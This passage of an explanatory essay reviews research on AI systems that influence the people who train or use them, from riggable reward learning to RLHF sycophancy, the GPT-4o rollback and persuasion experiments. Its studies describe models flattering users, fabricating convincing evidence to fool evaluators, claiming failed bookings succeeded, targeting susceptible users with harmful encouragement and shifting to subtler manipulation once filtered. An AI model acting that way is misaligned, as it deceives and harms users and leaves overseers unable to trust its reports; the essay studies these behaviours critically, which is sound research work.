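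Riggable processes allow something worse. Take the child who knows that its mother will say banker and its father doctor, and suppose that asking the mother costs a point whichever career is right. The scores are then:

| | Scored as a banker | Scored as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns. But if the child asks its mother, the first column counts and it scores 9, and if it asks its father, the second column counts and it scores 1. So the child asks its mother, even though that is the worse action under every reward function it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that every riggable process would lead to one after some relabelling of its reward functions, such as a change in how many points each career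 is worth.

They also trained agents with Q-learning on a small grid with two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Even when an agent already had the information that its mother would say "banker", it went to ask her before collecting the money. It scored 9.5, but would have scored 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. Because it had asked neither parent, it still gave the banker reward function half weight, which made its score 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, which either parent would have given it, its score was −0.1.

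### Fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong had earlier described two ways a system told to satisfy human preferences could succeed by changing the human. In one, the system counts any goal the person agrees to, so it can look for the goal that is easiest to satisfy and make the person fanatical about it. An assistant that taught Alice to live for cheap burgers would have done this.

It should be possible in principle to detect fanatics. Suppose that designers rescale the points the system gets for satisfying different goals. This makes no difference unless the system can influence which goal the person has, in which case a different goal may now earn the most points, and the system will try to turn the person into a fanatic for that goal instead. A person whose final values depend heavily on the system's scoring has probably been manipulated. The theorem about relabelling reward functions relies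 on a similar sensitivity.

But the system could instead turn the person into a yes-man who agrees to whatever it suggests. Such a person would be useful to systems with very different scoring, so rescaling the points wouldn't change the result and the test wouldn't detect the manipulation. Yes-men are also a particular problem for learning from feedback, because a burger fanatic would at least object if the assistant switched to salads, while a yes-man would approve of both.

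### Influencing the answer by asking

Kanwal and Tran concluded that a system can influence people just by asking them questions, and *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* also emphasises this. Alice may say a burger if an assistant asks what she would enjoy eating tonight, but soup if it asks what she will be glad to have eaten. Both answers can be sincere. Someone with conflicting motives may settle on whichever one a question brings to mind, which makes it hard to distinguish manipulating people from simply asking about their preferences.

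*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect on purpose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a preference model, an assumption about how people's comparisons depend on their underlying reward function. The usual assumption for tasks with several steps is that people prefer the clip that collects more reward. Another is that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one closer to the best possible decisions. In the paper's lottery example, a winning ticket is better than a losing one when judged by reward, but buying either was a mistake when judged by regret.

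Researchers tried to make people's choices fit a given preference model, rather than look for the model that fits people best. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of routes. Showing them each route's total reward or regret moved their answers towards the corresponding model. Training participants to calculate reward or regret themselves, with ten people per group, also moved answers that way. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards the reward model, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

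Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is plausible in this experiment, because the researchers had taught everyone the rules of the game and could check each learned reward function against them. Nobody can make that check for Alice's dinner. Without it, a closer fit between people's answers and a model is weak evidence that a system has learned the right goal. In the experiment, training people to follow the reward model improved the fit but made the learned reward function worse, which the researchers attribute to a technical problem with that model. When they trained people to use regret in one game and tested them in another, the learned reward function improved even though the fit didn't.

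Here people chose the questions to get more accurate results. A learning system that could choose its own questions, and scored higher after some answers than others, would have an incentive to ask questions that led to the higher-scoring answers, like the child choosing which parent to ask.

### Stated priorities and ratings

Designers might hope to check what people reward against what those people say they want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) made this comparison using PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how important seven qualities of a chatbot's answers were to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100.

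Length, which the survey never asked about, had the strongest association with ratings. Among answers to the same question, those one standard deviation longer were rated about 5.6 points higher on average. People's stated priorities predicted almost nothing about which measurable features of the text they rewarded. The number of cautionary phrases, for example, served as a rough measure of safety. On average across such measures, people who gave a quality more importance did not reward its measure detectably more than people who gave it less.

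The result depended on how the researchers measured the qualities, so it doesn't show that people don't know what they want. People who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants had judged strong on it. Specific requests were also informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later gave length less weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their text measures were crude. Most corresponded only weakly to what participants perceived, so some of the apparent gap between what people said they wanted and how they rated models may come from the measures.

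The question of whether people want long answers for their own sake is a version of the burger problem. Participants also judged longer answers to be more factual and informative, so they may have been rewarding information, or length may have made the answers seem more informative than they were. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the effect could come from the reward function or from the planner. Either way, a chatbot trained on these ratings would learn to write long answers.

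Learning each person's preferences did little to improve predictions of which answers they would prefer. A general model ranked pairs of answers correctly 65.8 percent of the time. Adding the best personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they valued length, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate that person's preferences reliably.

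### Users who give in to temptation

Time spent is an even less reliable signal than ratings. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user as two decision-makers, a deliberate "system 2" and an impulsive "system 1" that may keep scrolling after system 2 wants to stop. The worthwhile part of a session lasts 1/(1 − q) steps on average, where q describes how long the content stays worthwhile. The regretted part lasts p/(1 − p) steps, where p describes how hard it is to stop.

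Suppose system 2 gains 1 point from each worthwhile step and loses 1 point from each regretted step. With q = 0.8 and p = 0, the user stays for 5 steps and gains 5 points. If p rises to 0.9, the user stays for another 9 steps, all regretted, and ends up at −4. With better content, the user could also have stayed for 14 steps but gained 14 points. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish between these two 14-step sessions.

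Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks whether users could correct such a system by being selective. In one example, someone wants calm music for work but also loves a distracting singer. The user's deliberate "system 2" decides whether to start listening, and their impulsive "system 1" decides how long to continue. If the singer's songs keep the user listening for 20 tracks on average and calm music for 5, the user has to decline the singer's songs more than three times out of four before calm music becomes the better choice for a recommender that maximises listening. The user gives up some enjoyment each time they decline.

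Shirali shows that acting strategically is worthwhile only for users who plan beyond a critical horizon. Those who plan over a shorter period end up serving the algorithm's objective instead. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that does nothing except show disapproval, can shorten that horizon considerably. The results are theoretical and assume that users' interests stay fixed during a session and that the algorithm has enough data to respond optimally to their strategies. If the recommender could also change the user's taste in music, the user would have to show it what they like while resisting its influence on that taste.

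### What an uninfluenceable learner would require

To make a learner uninfluenceable, designers have to specify the rule η from the formal definition. This means deciding in advance which facts about the world determine the right reward function, so that a person's answers count only as evidence about those facts.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an envelope to show when an agent can influence the goal it is learning. If the agent has to maximise the reward function someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what that function is. If it has to maximise whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If it has to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on, it can still tamper with the envelope but gains nothing, since what it writes isn't evidence of what the person would have written. This counterfactual method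 can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

The rule doesn't specify which counterfactual to use. In the grid experiments, the researchers stipulated that the right career was the one the mother would name, and they scored every agent by that standard. When the parents might disagree, an agent that asked the father, who was nearer, did badly partly because the researchers had chosen to count the mother's answer. For Alice, the counterfactual could be the no-action baseline or what she would want under idealised conditions. If she had no preference, the rule would have to assign her one.

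An uninfluenceable learner could still influence Alice. It couldn't change its goal by changing her. But if its goal was her health, it might frighten her because that worked better than advising her.

Human feedback doesn't supply such a rule. People rate an answer after reading it, and a rating from someone the answer has misled looks the same as a rating from someone it has informed, which is why language models can learn to exploit user ratings. Correcting for this would require information about how the system's own behaviour affects what people say. That effect is part of the planner, which can't be inferred from people's behaviour alone. Developers could prevent the system from steering the feedback by collecting it all first and then freezing the reward function, but they would then be unable to correct their mistakes.

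Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make a process uninfluenceable, designers would have to work out a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable while still letting people specify and revise it.

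## Language models trained on human approval

Chatbot developers usually train a model on people's ratings, release it, then gather more ratings and train it again. Each round of ratings comes from people who have just read the model's answers.

### Where the rater's state of mind enters

Suppose Alice asks a chatbot whether eating a burger every evening is bad for her. Either Alice rates the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or a paid rater compares it with another answer. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model or to update the language model directly. Either way, the next version becomes more likely to give answers like the ones people rated highly.

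Raters score an answer after it has already affected their state of mind, and that state of mind influences the reward. If the answer calmed Alice down, she is calm when she rates it. A causal influence diagram would show a path from the answer through the rater's state of mind to the reward, so the system can have an instrumental control incentive, meaning an incentive to influence that state of mind as a means to higher reward. Approval training comes close to scoring a system by the preferences a person ends up with.

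*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities. R* is what developers want, such as a correct answer. R^human is the judgement of a person with limited time. R^train is the score that training maximises, usually a reward model's prediction of R^human. If people rate confident arguments too highly, R^train will be too high for those arguments as well, and training can then raise both R^train and R^human without raising R*.

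Training on human approval rewards pleasing answers whenever people rate them above better ones. It doesn't follow that a model will learn to pick out susceptible users and manipulate them, or that any product has done so. There is much less evidence for those claims.

### Sycophancy in ordinary models

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when that is inaccurate or against their interests. It is the mildest expected result of approval training, and researchers have observed it many times. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, found in 2022 that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants for answers that matched users' views, gave in to them on factual questions or copied their mistakes. *From Preference Data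 to Personalization* (2026) traces later tests to these two papers.

A model may also change its answer under very little pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which ten models, tested on seven classification tasks, changed an average of 46 percent of their answers when asked only "are you sure?"

Changing an answer isn't always sycophantic, since the first answer may have been wrong. SycEval, a test in which a scripted user disputes the model's answers, therefore counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts only the changes from right to wrong. It combines SycEval with two other tests, which measure whether a model echoes users' opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, and whether it excessively protects their self-image. A model could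 do well on one of these tests and badly on another, for example by keeping a correct answer when a user disputes it but overpraising a user's new diet.

Sycophancy scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that phrasing a user's claim as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy. It also notes that an automated judge usually decides what counts as sycophantic, often without being checked against what people perceive. Rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, and a lower score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a new model is no longer sycophantic.

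It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from approval training. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* credits Sharma and colleagues with tracing it to a training signal that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious, because models may already learn some sycophancy from their training text before anyone rates them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* addresses this by running its three tests at several stages of training. Training for other goals can also increase sycophancy. A *Nature* paper from April 2026, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), reports that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

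### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models side with people who ask for personal advice and how this affects those people.

They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. Another set described harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Of the answers that clearly approved or disapproved, 47 percent approved. These rates may be out of date because newer models have since been released, but the experiments on people don't depend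 on the rates.

In two of those experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or agreed with the forum. In a third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not.

In the third experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right than people who talked to the non-sycophantic one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 75 percent of participants in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent in the sycophantic condition.

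Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the two experiments that presented every reply as coming from an AI system, they rated their likelihood of returning 13 percent higher after sycophantic replies. This is good evidence that approval training rewards pleasing answers, because the replies that made people less willing to make amends would have earned the higher ratings.

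In one experiment, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less and thought its advice was worse, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Writing the reply in a warm rather than a neutral style also had no significant effect on participants' judgement.

The main weakness is that the experiments compare approval with disapproval and include neither a neutral condition nor a no-action baseline, so some of the difference could have come from the non-sycophantic model talking people into apologising. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts in the live conversations. Some participants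 who were told they were right may therefore have been right. The experiments also measured what people intended just after the conversation, which may differ from what they went on to do.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that something was wrong, so it changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

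OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

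Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive response from users. Like the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, such a choice can favour more pleasing versions even if users' ratings play no part in training.

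This is the clearest case of the problem in a deployed product, but the account comes from OpenAI itself, and several things changed at the same time. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs data, and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It said that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but it described a model that was too agreeable in general and gave no indication that the model had learned to single out susceptible users.

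In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to regret. But training for long-term satisfaction also rewards a model for changing the user, as in the click example, and someone who has grown used to constant agreement may be satisfied with it for years.

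### Convincing answers that are no more correct

Readers can discount a compliment if they notice it. They have more trouble with a false argument that they don't have time to check.

Wen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models better at producing such arguments. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote programs. It was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

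The researchers then asked people to judge the models' work, without telling them whether it was produced before or after this training. The 35 evaluators in the reading task had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 programming students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. A false positive here is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted as correct.

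| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes in the reading task before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

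The trained reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled, less readable code that passed the tests evaluators thought of. One of its programs passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but evaluators could easily find its mistake.

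Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined this experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained saw a version of the passage so short that it lacked the information needed to answer the question in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. In those cases, the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the model could improve only by becoming more persuasive.

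Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on details of the set-up besides the missing text.

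The critics did not repeat the study with human evaluators, retrain with the specific reward model or rerun the programming experiment, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. So the finding that Wen and colleagues' models misled the people who judged them still stands, but the critique weakens the claim that ordinary training has this effect. The evidence still supports the narrower conclusion that training on approval teaches persuasion when the model can't easily be right or the judge can't tell whether it is. This fits Wen and colleagues' own comparison, in which models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong.

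This narrower problem could still become common as people ask models for work they can't check. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general incentive to mislead. They regard feedback from users as a separate danger, with stronger evidence behind it than the danger from paid raters' feedback.

### Learning which users to manipulate

A model usually has little information about a paid rater, but a user's messages may reveal a great deal about the person giving feedback. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users to investigate what a model could learn to do with that information.

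They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and created four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, users described a harmful temptation, such as gambling or violence, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot tried to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see this and tended to react badly if they heard about it.
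- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did, they enjoyed it at first and gave higher ratings.
- In political conversations, users revealed their opinions through their questions.

Another language model played the user and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from good and bad examples without needing two answers to the same question. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

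Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot told a pharmacist with a lottery addiction that taking medicine from work to sell was a clever plan, and advised her to watch the inventory. When bookings failed, it claimed they had succeeded or suggested that the user might not want to travel after all. In the advice conversations, it left out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It had often agreed with users' politics from the start, and it came to agree with even the most extreme views. The conversations were only one or two turns long, so training only on short-term results would not have prevented this behaviour.

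The researchers thought it unrealistic that every user of a therapy chatbot would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour, so they made only some users susceptible. Short background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The independent users gave good ratings only to good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

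Made-up ratings show why such a small share can be enough. Suppose susceptible users give 9 points for encouragement and 5 for good advice, while other users give 2 and 8. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94, while encouraging everyone earns only 2.14. A chatbot that can't tell users apart would earn more by encouraging everyone only if more than 60 percent were susceptible. But a chatbot that can tell them apart can encourage only the susceptible users and average 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02. This targeting earns the highest average rating however few susceptible users there are. It raises the overall average by only 0.08 points, but it adds 4 points in each conversation with a susceptible user.

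The chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one follow-up, half the users were susceptible, and their notes differed from the others' only in favourite colour. The chatbot targeted the users who liked red. In another follow-up, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their responses. It became harmful in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with the others.

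#### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully, and trained the chatbot on the rest. They tried several versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users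 out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after the original training. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the untrained model. These tests average over ordinary questions, which the model answered normally.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes while planning to deceive them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, but they warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so it is uncertain evidence of an intention to manipulate.

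#### From simulated users to products

The experiment shows that a common kind of training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reliably reward it and the model can identify them. The result also held for Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment didn't measure how many real users reward manipulation. Real people often don't rate answers, and their ratings are probably much noisier than those of a model instructed to play a gullible patient. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that booking tools don't always fail and that harmful choices don't usually lead to better ratings, but they argue that a small minority of users would be enough to produce manipulation. A small minority does seem enough to create the incentive, but if its ratings are noisy, they might give the model too little data to learn from.

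The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study don't clearly show a change in preferences either. The researchers call the chatbot's behaviour "feedback gaming" because it exploits flaws in how users give ratings, and they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the users themselves. The therapy users wanted to gamble or drink before the conversation. The advice users come closer to showing a change in preferences, since the chatbot affected what they decided to do.

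The evidence of targeting in real products is only suggestive. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do seriously harmful things came from some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They think one company's training for engagement could explain the behaviour in published screenshots. But there are only a few such cases, and companionship platforms may attract more vulnerable users regardless of how they train their models.

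Studies of real conversations, such as Anthropic's, can find harmful exchanges. But to show that training caused a model to target certain users, researchers would have to compare how it treats different kinds of users before and after training on their feedback. Outsiders without the training data could easily miss the behaviour, because it may appear only with users like those in that data.

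## What experiments show about AI changing beliefs and choices

Williams and colleagues' chatbots manipulated simulated users. To test whether AI systems can influence real people, researchers usually run randomised experiments. Participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposed policy. The researchers then randomly assign them either to talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement or to join a control group that doesn't, and everyone rates the statement again. If the average final rating is 60 in the chatbot group and 50 in the control group, the chatbot shifted opinion by 10 percentage points. Everyone could have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50, so the result doesn't mean that the chatbot converted one person in ten. The control group serves as the no-action baseline, so the size of the effect also depends on what that group did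 instead.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The study, later published in *Science*, covered 707 political issues and 19 language models, including some of the most advanced as of May 2025. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation.

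Models shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average when their only instruction was to be as persuasive as they could. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But how developers trained a model after this initial training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers treat as equal in size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

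Tailoring arguments to the individual helped much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and sometimes also their age, gender and politics. This increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1. The result doesn't conflict with Williams and colleagues' finding that a chatbot learned to target susceptible users, because their chatbot used information about a user to select whether to behave harmfully at all, whereas these models were used to persuade everyone.

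Giving people facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, with a shift of 10.6 points. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of values the listener already holds), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

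#### Accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of those claims using a language model with web search, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was prompted to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. Overall, the newer version was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one.

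The false claims don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they also found no sign that false claims worked better than true ones after accounting for the total number of claims. A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model pressed to produce a lot of evidence quickly will get some of it wrong.

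#### Rewarding a change of opinion

In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted shift.

Using the reward model to choose among drafts made the open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive. A small Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The share of accurate claims from the Llama models fell by 2.2 points. The reward model scored only the predicted change in opinion, so it did not penalize false claims.

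This is an unusually clear case of an objective that rewards changing people's opinions, and it worked with real participants and a fairly simple method. The researchers had asked everyone for their opinion before and after, which gave them data that few products collect. A company that records only clicks or ratings would reward opinion change much less directly.

The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 percent of the model's claims would be inaccurate, they estimated.

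### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

A shift of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people. Participants in the UK exchanged text messages about one of ten policies with either a person or an AI system, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

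| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift against control |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 87 crowd workers who did best in a tournament of 1,154 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Eight paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | Sixteen paid hours of research and seven of practice | 9.7 points |

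The AI systems beat every group by 4 to 8 points. The debaters had chosen the policies they expected to argue best. In every group but the first, the highest-ranked persuaders won prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person.

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

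The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

This suggests that the AI systems were more persuasive because they said more, rather than because they had any special insight into people. The limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it can't show which mattered most. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why. The effects of individual claims may add up, or making more claims may increase the chance that one appeals to the listener, or give the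 impression of a strong case.

Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had a similar problem with false arguments they didn't have time to check, and a participant who receives 300 words at once has even less time.

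#### Donations

People may say they agree with something without being willing to act on it, so the researchers also measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each of 2,888 participants talked with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI system that discussed an unrelated topic. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

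Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The money was real, but the amounts were very small, and people may give away a bonus they have just received more easily than their own savings. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. The canvassers had to do all their fundraising by typing, which the AI could do faster.

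#### How long the effects lasted

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again. Among 2,782 people who rated the policies five to ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

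The 2025 experiments found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. The models and issues differed, so these figures don't describe a single rate of decay, but in each case most of the effect of one conversation disappeared. The few points that remained are still important evidence that opinions changed, because someone who was just being polite to the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer most of a year later. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real-world effect may depend on how often people talk with AI systems. None of these experiments tested daily conversations with the same persuasive system.

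### Trying manipulative tactics and succeeding with them

All these systems were trying to persuade people, and many mostly used what looked like evidence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied how often a model uses tactics that bypass a person's reasoning and, separately, whether people change their minds. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and counted eight tactics as manipulative, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency.

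Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were invented. The researchers assigned participants to one of three conditions:

- The model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- The model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its instructions forbade deception and misinformation.
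- Participants read a set of cards that favoured one option, without talking to a model.

Afterwards, they stated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition, asking to speak to an adviser or giving up part of a bonus.

Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison is stricter than one with an unrelated chat. It measures what a conversation adds to biased reading material, but not how far the cards themselves moved people. The cards seem to have been especially effective for supplements, where they appeared as reviews from other consumers.

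In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one of the manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8 percent did when it was told only what to promote. Another language model identified the tactics, after the researchers had checked its judgements against those of human annotators.

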